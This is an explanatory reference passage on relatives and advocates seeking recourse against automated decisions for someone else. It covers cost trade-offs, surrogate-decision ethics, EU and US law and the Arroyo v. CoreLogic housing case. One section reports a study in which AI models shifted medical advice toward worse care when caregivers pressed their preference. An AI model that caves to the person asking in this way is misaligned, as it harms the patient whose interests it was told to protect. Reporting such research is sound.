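The formula for individual recourse finds the easiest action, a, in A(x) that changes the decision, f(x + a). When a representative acts, the lender still judges the affected person's features, x, so a daughter who saves 7 thousand in her own account does not raise her mother's score.

The set of possible actions changes because it depends on what two people can do. Applicant D cannot work overtime from a hospital bed, but her daughter can pay money into D's account or write to the lender. The daughter also needs the legal power to act, since a bank may refuse to discuss D's account with her without it. Some actions remain impossible for any representative, such as sitting an exam in D's place.

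There are now two costs as well: the effort the representative makes and the burden on the person represented. No published recourse method appears to have taken up the suggestion by Karimi and colleagues that costs and feasible actions should reflect both people's limits. The formula below is this reference's own illustration of what that would involve:

> minimise burden(a; x) + w × effort(a; r), subject to f(x + a) = favourable and a ∈ A(x, r)

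- r is the representative, including their legal powers, money and time.
- A(x, r) is the set of actions that the affected person's situation allows and the representative is able and authorised to take.
- burden(a; x) is what the action costs the affected person.
- effort(a; r) is what it costs the representative.
- w is the weight of the representative's effort relative to the affected person's burden.

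### Whose cost should count?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a simpler change, seeing no reason why a system could not use the fiduciary's costs instead of the affected person's. This can go badly wrong. Suppose that D really is 7 thousand short and her daughter has authority over her affairs. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Daughter's effort | Burden on D |
|---|---|---|
| Sell D's home through an agent | 5 | 60 |
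| Sell D's jewellery and furniture piece by piece | 8 | 15 |
| Give D 7 thousand from the daughter's savings | 30 | 1 |

Selling D's home is the best action if only the daughter's effort counts, and a gift of the daughter's own savings is best if only D's burden counts. When the formula includes both, with a weight w on the daughter's effort, the gift is best when w is below about 0.64, selling D's belongings is best between 0.64 and 15, and selling the home is best only when w is above 15. Counting only the fiduciary's effort therefore leads to the same choice as giving that effort a weight above 15.

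A fiduciary's effort also probably should not be weighed against the affected person's burden at all, since a fiduciary is supposed to put that person first. The system could instead treat effort as a limit and find the action that burdens D least among those her daughter can manage. If the daughter's limit were 10, the system would recommend selling the belongings. If it were 5, only the home sale would be left, so the system would also need a maximum burden and should recommend nothing when every available action exceeds it.

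The suggestion works better for the hospital patient, because that case is an appeal. Correcting a label requires almost nothing of the patient, so nearly all the effort falls on the relatives who make the calls and gather the documents. Recourse in the narrow sense instead requires a change in the affected person's own circumstances, and that person lives with the result no matter who arranges it.

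Research on AI healthcare advice shows that an adviser can easily favour the person asking. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a caregiver sought advice for an older parent, a child or an animal. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference materials. In some conversations, the caregiver asked for a course of care that was worse for the patient.

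They then looked at cases in which a model had given appropriate advice when first asked a neutral question. When a caregiver expressed a preference for worse care over up to five exchanges, the share of cases in which the advice became inappropriate was 10 to 51 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than with neutral follow-up questions. Of the five styles of caregiver they tested, the one who stressed practical constraints influenced every model most. GPT-5.6 Sol's advice became inappropriate in 65% of cases when the caregiver gave practical reasons, and in 34% when the caregiver simply stated the preference.

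In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers also had the patient express the same preference. Overall, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of a caregiver's preference, and the models often failed to ask what the patient wanted. One language model played the caregivers and another judged the advice, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 conversations also found that the preference for worse care made inappropriate advice more common. The study concerns medical advice, so it gives no failure rate for recourse. Its models were at least told the patient's interests, whereas a recourse system that used only the representative's costs would leave out the affected person's interests by design.

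### When the representative needs an appeal

Now suppose that the lender's file on D is wrong. It shows an income of 44 thousand and savings of 1 thousand, which gives a score of 46, but it omits a savings account holding $7,000. D's actual savings are 8 thousand, so her correct score is 44 + 2 × 8 = 60, which is exactly the cutoff and means she already qualified.

D's daughter opens the refusal letter, which advises D to save 7 thousand more. If the daughter pays in that amount herself, D gets the loan, but the daughter has spent her own money on something the lender already owed her mother. D needs to appeal instead. A bank statement would settle the appeal, with little effort for the daughter and almost no burden on D.

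The daughter can only appeal if she knows about the account, and D may be too ill to mention it. Representatives in general face this problem, because they may not know what the affected person knows. For example, the notice that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano drafted invites people to appeal if they believe they already fit the successful profile. An affected person can often tell at once whether they do, but a representative may have to investigate.

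*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on such personal knowledge. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. Even if better results would have got him an interview, that alone doesn't show discrimination. But he had reports from earlier jobs indicating that the disorder had not affected his work. Another applicant with the same test results might have no such evidence, so anyone appealing on Behm's behalf would have to know that the reports existed.

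Huang and Grote also explain that an appeal is harder to pursue than a recommendation because the person appealing has to find the error, and the decision-maker may not want it found. Someone following a recommendation assumes that the decision was sound and that the decision-maker is cooperating. Huang and Grote allow for experts to help the affected person interpret the evidence. They set a fairly low bar for that evidence, which should show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. The daughter's bank statement would easily meet this standard.

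They propose letting affected people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model. If the lender extended this to representatives, the daughter could enter savings of 8 thousand and see that the decision changes. She would then know that the missing account is worth pursuing, but only if she already suspected it existed.

### What people who help with appeals actually do

There is little research on representatives in algorithmic recourse. The most detailed evidence on how intermediaries help people challenge decisions comes from public services that did not use algorithms. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed applicants, officials and intermediaries in two places. In villages near Chennai, India, members of the Indigenous Irula community were applying for land deeds with help from a non-governmental organisation.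 In the Boston area of the US, people were seeking affordable housing with help from case managers and lawyers.

The interviews show the work of seeking recourse and the risk of retaliation as separate burdens. Before the Indian organisation got involved, families lost income whenever they took time off to travel to government offices. Its coordinators took over much of the paperwork and follow-up, but applicants still had to attend some meetings and still risked retaliation. Residents of one village said that a local leader had ranked them lower on the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. A coordinator can travel on a family's behalf, but the leader could still retaliate against the family, so even an appeal can burden the person represented.

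Different intermediaries could also take different actions. The coordinators kept dated copies of applications and got officials to sign them, which made it hard to claim later that an application had never arrived. The organisation's lawyer could ask a court to force a decision. In the US, one case manager noticed that housing staff were demanding information that state rules did not require. Lawyers there knew which facts would persuade a hearing officer. A tenant might apologise and promise that a problem won't happen again, while a lawyer would present evidence that the tenant was being treated for its cause.

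One applicant in the US won an appeal with a case manager's help but still said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Much research on recourse assumes that people need to understand a decision before they can get it reversed. In this case, it was enough that the case manager understood it. The applicant, an immigrant, was reluctant to challenge the authority and said she would not do so again.

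Karusala and colleagues conclude that clear information is necessary but often not enough. Their study cannot show how much intermediaries improve the chance of success, because it did not compare similar applicants with and without help. They also recruited many participants through the intermediaries, and a worker from the Indian organisation translated the Tamil interviews, which may have discouraged criticism.

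People who could act for themselves may also want a representative. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed a fictional official letter to 21 people who had rented out their homes. The letter said the city had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental, that officials used an AI system in such investigations, and that the penalty could reach €21,750. Many participants wanted an independent third party with both legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and knew of similar cases. Nobody in the study had to pay for this help or hand over control of a real case, so demand in practice might be lower.

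In the study closest to algorithmic recourse, *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for challenging a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, simple explanations that took account of how the information might affect a client emotionally. A counsellor therefore needs material for two audiences, the agency and the client, whereas a standard recourse recommendation is written for one. The study examined what counsellors need from such a tool, not whether using it would get more decisions reversed.

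Any system that relies on intermediaries also needs enough of them. A housing official in the Boston area told Karusala and colleagues that most legal organisations there focused on people at risk of losing their homes, and that fewer helped those whose applications had failed. Applicants generally had ten days to answer the housing authority's letters, so help could easily come too late. Karusala and colleagues suggest asking applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them, and letting them name someone to receive copies of official messages. If D had named her daughter on the loan application, the refusal would have reached someone able to respond while D was in hospital.

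## What gives one person the right to seek recourse for another, and how should they choose?

Receiving her mother's refusal letter doesn't settle what D's daughter has the right to do about it. She could send the lender a missing bank statement or sell her mother's furniture, and D may not have agreed to either. Philosophers have mostly discussed such questions in medicine, where relatives choose treatment for patients who can't, and in politics, where people speak for groups that never appointed them.

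### Where authority comes from

Consent is the clearest source of authority. While people can still decide for themselves, they can name a representative and limit what that person may do, as patients do with an advance directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes directives that name who should decide from those, often called living wills, that give principles for the decision. D could combine the two by authorising her daughter to appeal refusals but not to sell her home.

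Many people never write a directive. Most US states then tell doctors to turn to relatives in a fixed order, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* This assumes that close relatives know the patient and wish them well, which may not be true of an estranged son. A court can examine the particular relative before appointing them, but it may still choose someone the patient would have rejected.

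Some helpers have no formal appointment. Salkin's *Speaking for Others* discusses informal political representatives, who speak or act for a group without being formally elected or selected. Her examples range from Martin Luther King Jr. to a neighbour at a city council meeting. They become representatives when an audience treats them as speaking for the group. A lender could therefore make a charity the representative of refused applicants just by consulting it and treating the charity's answer as the applicants' own.

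Townsend and Lupin point out that someone can become a group's authorised representative by taking on the role when nobody objects. But an audience may treat someone as a spokesperson when neither that person nor the group accepts the arrangement. Silence from refused applicants is especially weak evidence of consent, because they rarely know one another and can't object to a representative they have never heard of.

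### Speaking for someone can displace them

In the best-known discussion of uninvited help, *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. One of her examples is the Canadian author Anne Cameron, who wrote about Native women in the first person. In 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because they found her work disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed.

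Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), set out two claims behind the worry about speaking for others. The first is that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how much authority those words carry. The second is that when privileged people have spoken for less privileged people, they have often reinforced the oppression of the group they spoke for.

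Alcoff adds that anyone who speaks for others also describes them from the speaker's own point of view. D's daughter might get the lender to review the refusal by saying that her mother is too confused to manage money. D could then get the loan but find that the lender's staff no longer speak to her directly.

Yet Alcoff rejects the conclusion that people should speak only for themselves. Staying silent can do harm, it weakens political action, and it may come from a wish to avoid criticism. Some people also can't speak for themselves. The hospital patient in the previous section will still be billed if relatives keep quiet out of respect.

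She instead asks people who want to speak for others to examine why they want to, consider how their position shapes what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at its effects. For a representative, accountability is the most practical of these. D, or someone on her side, must be able to see what her daughter told the lender and correct it.

Inviting a member of the disadvantaged group to speak is only a partial solution. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects that this practice gives disproportionate power to the group's elite, as *Jacobin* reported in *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022). A lender that sets up a panel of refused applicants may likewise hear mainly from those with the most time and confidence.

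### What the person would choose, or what is good for them

Someone with authority to act still needs a basis for choosing. Medical ethics offers two. Substituted judgment means making the choice that the person would make if they were able to, and its justification is respect for autonomy. The best interests standard means choosing what would be good for the person, and its justification is beneficence, the duty to benefit others. The usual legal view puts them in order:

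1. Follow the person's advance directive if it covers the decision.
2. Otherwise, work out what the person would have chosen from their past decisions and values.
3. Use best interests if the person has never been able to make such decisions, or if nobody knows enough about their wishes.

The two standards can give different answers for D. Of the previous section's three ways to find 7 thousand, a gift from her daughter placed the smallest burden on D, so it is the best option under a simple best interests test. But if D has always refused to take money from her children, substituted judgment rules it out.

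A person's best interests may depend on what she herself cares about, and so may differ from what an average person would want. Jaworska's encyclopedia entry gives the example of a child who can't understand a complex medical choice but cares deeply about painting or dancing. The child's representative should take those attachments seriously, but they are not decisive, because she may not realise that something she wants would destroy other things she values.

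People who lose capacity raise a harder problem, because their interests can change. Suppose D develops dementia. She used to insist she would never sell her home, but now she is lonely there and keeps asking to move in with her daughter. Selling the home would also satisfy the lender.

Ronald Dworkin would give priority to D's earlier wishes if she can no longer direct her own life. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying company, from critical interests, such as seeing what one values become reality. In his view, D's critical interest in keeping the home survives even if she no longer understands it. Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision can affect only a person's present and future, so there is no use in serving interests the person no longer has.

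*Deciding for Others* (1990), by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, considers an extreme case in which dementia changes someone so much that a different individual now exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that if this new individual is still a person, the earlier individual has no right to control her affairs. If she is no longer a person, the earlier individual keeps "something like a property right" over what happens to her. Jaworska considers it controversial to claim such a right over a conscious being.

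Jaworska's own view is that people keep authority over their lives for as long as they can value things, even if they can't work out how to act on those values. A representative's job is then to help them do so. This view suits recourse well, because D may know that she wants to live with her daughter without being able to deal with an estate agent or a lender. The view doesn't help when someone is unconscious, since the representative then has only the person's past wishes to rely on.

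### How well do representatives predict a person's wishes?

Substituted judgment works only if the representative can tell what the person would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested this with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (people who decide for a patient). Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

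*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives a margin of error of 63% to 72% for that figure. Accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but 58% for those about dementia, where patients are more likely to need a surrogate.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found a similar median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the studies reporting between 64% and 75%. The two reviews probably share some early studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

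Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them, but Clayton and colleagues list five articles in which planning or discussion did improve accuracy. In one study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked about end-of-life care in detail. But in a study of 2,750 pairs, such planning made surrogates less uncertain without reducing their errors. So even though D's consent gives her daughter authority, her daughter may not have much insight into what D would want.

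Even a high percentage of correct predictions can be misleading when nearly all patients give the same answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports that in one scenario, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Surrogates predicted 192 of the 200 answers correctly, or 96%. Someone who knew none of the patients and guessed that every patient wanted the drug would have got 195 right. The kappa score for this scenario was only 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

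Shalowitz and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2007, using a simple rule based on surveys of the US public. Under the rule, a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

A computer could replace a patient's relatives if only accuracy mattered, so Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decision is made or who makes it. The evidence is limited. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combines four studies and estimates that 54% of patients prefer to leave decisions to a surrogate, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 90%. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced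 surrogates interviewed supported using a statistical predictor as an aid. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests.

Many surrogates do not strictly follow substituted judgment. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *When Life Imitates Art*, a 2014 chapter from the American Bar Foundation, compares the accuracy studies to the *Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guess each other's answers. It argues that this focus on accuracy has distracted researchers from how surrogates actually decide.

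None of these studies tested whether a daughter can predict what her mother would give up for a loan. The closest evidence comes from a survey of Japanese breast cancer patients and their families, *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*. Independence in daily life was a priority for 88% of patients but only 65% of relatives, while financial stability was a priority for 48% of patients and 47% of relatives. But similar percentages don't show that each patient agreed with their own relative. The medical figures are a reason to doubt that relatives know what someone wants, but they don't measure how often relatives would be wrong about recourse.

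### Support instead of substitution

Disability rights advocates challenge the idea that one person should decide for another. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to act on them, for example by signing a contract. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, and argues that poor skills never justify taking away legal capacity.

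The Committee wants states to abolish guardianship and replace it with supported decision-making, in which the disabled person makes the decision with whatever help they need. A trusted friend might explain the options, or a bank might provide information in a form the person can understand. People can also plan ahead and should decide for themselves when the plan takes effect. D could write that her daughter may deal with the lender whenever D is in hospital, so nobody would have to test D's mental capacity first.

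Article 12 requires states to ensure equal access to bank loans, mortgages and other credit, so a lender that refused to deal with D because of her dementia would be acting against the article's aims.

If significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the Committee says decisions should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. It also wants protection against undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. That protection must still leave people free to take risks and make mistakes.

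In 2018, the Committee made its position stricter by correcting one word in its description of substitute decision-making. The original text described a system with three features: it removes a person's legal capacity, it lets others appoint the decision-maker, *and* decisions follow the person's objective best interests. The correction changed "and" to "or". Under the new wording, D's daughter could count as a substitute decision-maker even if D freely chose her, solely because she decides by best interests. The Committee has continued to press governments, and its recommendations, collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), include criticism of Finland for keeping large numbers of disabled people under guardianship.

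Abolishing substitute decision-making completely faces serious objections. When a person is unconscious, someone else has to decide, and finding the "best interpretation" of their wishes is very close to substituted judgment and will be wrong about as often. Support can also hide who is in control. A court can hold a guardian responsible for selling D's home, but if a supporter steers D towards selling and she signs the papers, the decision is officially her own.

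The hardest cases involve both risk and pressure. Suppose D wants to give her savings to a new friend. She has a right to make mistakes and a right to protection from manipulation, and someone has to judge which one applies.

The Committee's argument is strongest for people who can still express a preference, including many who now have guardians. An adult with little schooling who needs help with a lender's letter should get that help and still make the decision. The objections justify letting someone else decide only for the much smaller group of people whose wishes nobody can discover even with support.

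### When the representative has something to gain

The American Bar Foundation (2019) describes relatives of dying patients as choosing between the patient's interests and what is best for themselves or others. Recourse can create the same conflict. If D's daughter expects to inherit the home, she has a reason to sell her mother's belongings rather than the home, even if D would rather keep them and move. The daughter may believe she is being fair, and she may show none of the Committee's signs of undue influence, since she can favour the option that suits her without threatening or deceiving anyone.

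A paid representative may have a reason to settle too early. Suppose a welfare agency wrongly demands $8,000 from someone and offers to cancel $5,000 of it. An agent who takes 20% of whatever is cancelled would earn $1,000 by accepting. Another 20 hours of work would get the whole debt cancelled and raise the fee to $1,600, but the extra $600 comes to only $30 an hour. If the agent can earn $50 an hour on other cases, accepting the offer pays better. The client would then be $2,400 worse off, after fees, than if the whole debt had been cancelled. An hourly fee creates the opposite problem, because the agent earns more by prolonging the case.

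Organisations that campaign against unfair systems have a different conflict of interest. A group that wants a public ruling on the lender's model may prefer to reject a settlement that would give D her loan immediately. It may also look for applicants with simple, sympathetic cases. Declining D's case leaves her no worse off, but taking it and running it for someone else's benefit would wrong her. The group should therefore explain its aims before D agrees, and D should have the final say on any settlement.

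Disclosure offers little protection to someone who can't understand it. In that case, an independent person needs to review the representative's choices, especially when the representative stands to gain from them.

### Does it still serve the person's own agency?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value recourse because it lets people plan and direct their own lives, so it may seem strange for someone else to seek it for them. They accept that people are often their own best advocates. For example, if a height-scanning app at an amusement park wrongly measures someone as too short for a ride, that person can ask for a tape measure.

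But people can direct their own lives without carrying out every step themselves. Someone who hires a lawyer to fight an eviction is still pursuing their own plan. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien apply the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to recourse. This approach assesses people's situations by their real freedom to do and be what they value, which depends on resources such as money and social connections. A hospital patient who is too ill to appeal has a formal right to do so, but needs a representative to exercise it.

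This works only if the representative pursues the person's own goals. Pettit also counts respect as a robust good, because it reliably protects people from interference. If the daughter gets D the loan by selling a home that D wanted to keep, she gets the decision reversed but interferes with D's life.

The argument from planning also doesn't cover babies, who need a representative but have no plans to protect. Seeking recourse for a baby has to be justified by the baby's well-being or by the plans they will be able to make later.

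### Correcting an error and changing a life

An appeal usually needs less authority than an action that changes the person's life. Almost anyone would want the lender to consider an account missing from its file, so the daughter can appeal without knowing much about her mother's values. Whether to sell a home depends heavily on those values, which surrogates often misjudge. The daughter can also withdraw a mistaken appeal, but she may be unable to buy the home back.

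The table applies this reasoning to D. It is an ethical proposal, and the law may require more.

| Step | What it commits D to | Authority that seems sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the lender for more time | Almost nothing | A close relationship, if D has not objected |
| Send a statement for the missing account | Sharing some financial information | D's consent, or a close relationship if she is too ill to give it |
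| Accept a settlement | Giving up part of a claim | D's specific consent, or a formal appointment |
| Sell her home | A lasting change in how she lives | D's own decision with support; if that is impossible, a formal appointment, evidence of her wishes and independent review |

How much authority a representative needs should depend on how much the action commits the person to, not on whether it is called recourse or an appeal. Moving money between D's own accounts may count as recourse in the narrow sense, but it changes very little. Some appeals ask much more of a person. The job applicant with bipolar disorder in the previous section could challenge his test results only by revealing his diagnosis to an employer, so his representative would need his permission to do that, even with excellent evidence of discrimination.

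Illness doesn't always prevent a person from giving permission. A hospital patient on morphine may be unable to argue with an insurer but still be lucid for long enough to answer a question about selling a home.

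## Who may legally challenge an automated decision for another person?

A representative normally has only the legal rights of the person they represent. D's daughter therefore needs to know what D can demand from the lender and how to prove her authority to act for D.

### What the affected person can demand

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them and, if it makes decisions automatically, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 allows decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

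The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened both rights. In 2023, it ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given someone a poor score, which led a bank to refuse them a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would owe the applicant an explanation, and it might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

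The second ruling, in 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the assessment had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might suffice, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to the explanation.

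Under this ruling, D might learn that savings of 8 thousand would have got her the loan. But the lender would not have to consider whether she could save that much, or approve her once she had.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also applies when a human makes the final decision.

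It is unclear whether people can already use this right. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, with effect from 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date but 2 December 2027 for the rules on this group of high-risk systems. The amended *Article 113* applies that delay to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to be in force. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those delayed, so a lender could argue that D has no right to an explanation until December 2027.

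The European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, when it published the proposal for these amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The new wording would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

US law relies more on notices. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a business that refuses someone because of an outside agency's report must send an adverse-action notice. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023), the notice must state the refusal, the agency's contact details, and the person's right to a free copy of the report and to dispute its accuracy. Lenders must also give their principal reasons for refusing credit.

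None of these rights clearly entitles people to a list of steps that would lead to a better outcome. They are more useful for an appeal than for recourse in the narrow sense, because they help people find out what an organisation believed about them and object if it was wrong.

### Who can use these rights for someone else

The GDPR contains little about relatives and other individual helpers. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, national law determines who may make a request for another person. Organisations should check both the helper's identity and their authority. In practice, authority usually comes from one of the following sources.

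| Helper | Source of authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Legal responsibility for a child | Normally ends when the child becomes an adult |
| Guardian or conservator | A court order | Covers only the powers the court granted |
| Holder of a power of attorney | A document the person signed | The person must have had capacity when signing |
| Lawyer | The client's instructions | Someone must be able to give those instructions |

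If D signed a power of attorney before she became ill, her daughter may be able to request D's file and appeal. If D did not sign one and has lost the capacity to do so, her daughter may have to ask a court to appoint her to act for D.

California's privacy law has unusually detailed rules. A consumer may appoint a person or business as an authorised agent to make requests. The company receiving a request may ask for the consumer's signed permission and may check with the consumer directly, but it may not insist on a power of attorney. The law separately recognises requests from parents of minor children, holders of a power of attorney and conservators, so it also covers people who can't sign anything.

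California's rules on automated decisions let consumers, or agents they authorise, ask how a system reached a result about them and opt out of its use. In many cases, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human who can change the decision. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. However, the underlying privacy law largely exempts information covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which limits the law's use against credit and tenant-screening agencies.

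### Suing on someone else's behalf

A helper who has to go to court faces further rules. In the US, a "next friend" can bring a case for someone who can't bring it themselves. The leading decision is *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), in which one death row prisoner tried to appeal for another, Ronald Simmons, who had chosen not to. The Supreme Court said that a next friend must explain why the person can't act, for example because of mental incompetence, and must be truly dedicated to that person's best interests. It refused to hear the case because Simmons was competent and had made his own decision. D's daughter might qualify while D is incapacitated, but not if D recovers and decides to accept the refusal.

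Third-party standing is different because the helper sues in their own name and relies on someone else's rights. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a white defendant objected that prosecutors had excluded black people from his jury. The Supreme Court let him rely on the excluded jurors' rights and set out three conditions:

1. The person suing must have suffered an injury of their own.
2. They must have a close relationship with the person whose rights are at stake.
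3. Something must hinder that person from protecting their own interests.

A next friend doesn't need an injury of their own, because the case still belongs to the person they represent. Most relatives are therefore better suited to acting as a next friend than to suing in their own right. Some laws also leave little room for third-party claims. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, a company that violates a consumer's rights is liable to that consumer. A mother whose son is denied his file can therefore bring his claim for him but has no claim of her own under that law.

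### Carmen Arroyo and the missing file

Carmen Arroyo's case shows how hard it can be to act for someone even with a court appointment. In July 2015, her adult son Mikhail suffered a brain injury that left him unable to walk or talk. A Connecticut court appointed her as one of his conservators. By April 2016, he was ready to leave his nursing home, and she applied to move with him into a two-bedroom flat in her building.

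The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened new tenants with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product. CrimSAFE searched a database of criminal records and flagged any that met the housing provider's criteria. For Mikhail, the result was "Record(s) Found". The record was a Pennsylvania shoplifting charge from before his accident that had not led to a conviction.

The on-site manager couldn't see this, because WinnResidential showed the full records only to senior staff. She told Arroyo that Mikhail had been refused and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. WinnResidential had generated an adverse-action letter, but Arroyo never received it. The letter would have directed her to CoreLogic for a copy of the file and stated that reporting agencies could not give specific reasons for the refusal. WinnResidential later told a state agency that it didn't know the facts behind the record,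 although its executives had access to them.

Arroyo asked CoreLogic for a copy of her son's file. The trial court's findings give the sequence of events:

- **27 April 2016:** Arroyo calls the day after the refusal and explains that she is Mikhail's conservator. CoreLogic posts her a form two days later.
- **24 June:** She returns it without his social security number and some other details. She encloses a copy of her conservatorship certificate, which states that it is not valid without the court's impressed seal. No seal is visible on the copy.
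- **30 June:** CoreLogic writes to the address on the form, which is the nursing home's, and the letter comes back. Its internal notes record that it can't accept a conservatorship and needs a power of attorney.
- **7 September:** Arroyo calls again, and CoreLogic tells her to send a power of attorney. Mikhail lacks the mental capacity to grant one.
- **14 November:** After Arroyo passes on a lawyer's advice and CoreLogic's legal department reviews the request, the company agrees to accept the certificate if the seal is visible.
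- **15 November:** She faxes a completed form and the certificate, again with no visible seal. CoreLogic leaves three messages over the next five weeks, and she doesn't return them.

In late November, Arroyo turned to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit. By the end of December, WinnResidential had told her about the charge. She sent Mikhail's medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which told her in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn.

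With the centre's help, she had also filed a complaint against WinnResidential with a state human rights agency. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail ten days after the agency's hearing in June 2017, nearly 14 months after refusing him. It later agreed to pay $50,000 and train its staff in fair housing law.

Arroyo therefore got the decision reversed without having the file. The trial court could not determine why WinnResidential reversed it, so the reason may have been the withdrawn charge, the complaint or both.

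### What the courts decided

In 2018, Arroyo and the centre sued CoreLogic. She sued for herself and her son. A 2020 ruling by the same trial court, *Memorandum of Decision on Motions for Summary Judgment*, calls her his next friend, while the later decisions call her his conservator.

The trial court rejected the claim that CoreLogic had discriminated against Latino and African American applicants by making housing unavailable to them. It found that the housing provider chose which records mattered and who could see them, and then made the decision. But it ruled for Mikhail on the claim about access to his file. Arroyo had never sent valid proof of her authority, but from 30 June to 14 November 2016 CoreLogic had required a document she could not obtain. The court called this a wilful violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because the company's written policy had "entirely overlooked"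 people who can't appoint an agent. It awarded $1,000 in statutory damages, $3,000 in punitive damages, and legal fees. It awarded nothing for actual losses, because nobody had shown that Mikhail would have moved in sooner if CoreLogic had released the file.

In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that award in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). The court reasoned that Arroyo didn't send a certificate with a visible seal even after CoreLogic had clearly asked for one, so she could not show that the earlier, impossible demand had kept her from getting the file. The court also upheld the ruling on housing discrimination and held that the centre had no right to sue on its own behalf.

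The decision does not approve the demand for a power of attorney. A conservator would have a much stronger claim if they had sent a valid certificate and the company had still insisted on a power of attorney.

Arroyo also argued that the policy discriminated against disabled people. The judges rejected this partly because CoreLogic's written policy told staff to refer unusual cases to a supervisor, and partly because no other conservator had ever asked the company for a file. The second reason makes such a claim very hard for the first person who faces a barrier, because when requests of a particular kind are rare, there are few cases to count, however badly the company handles them.

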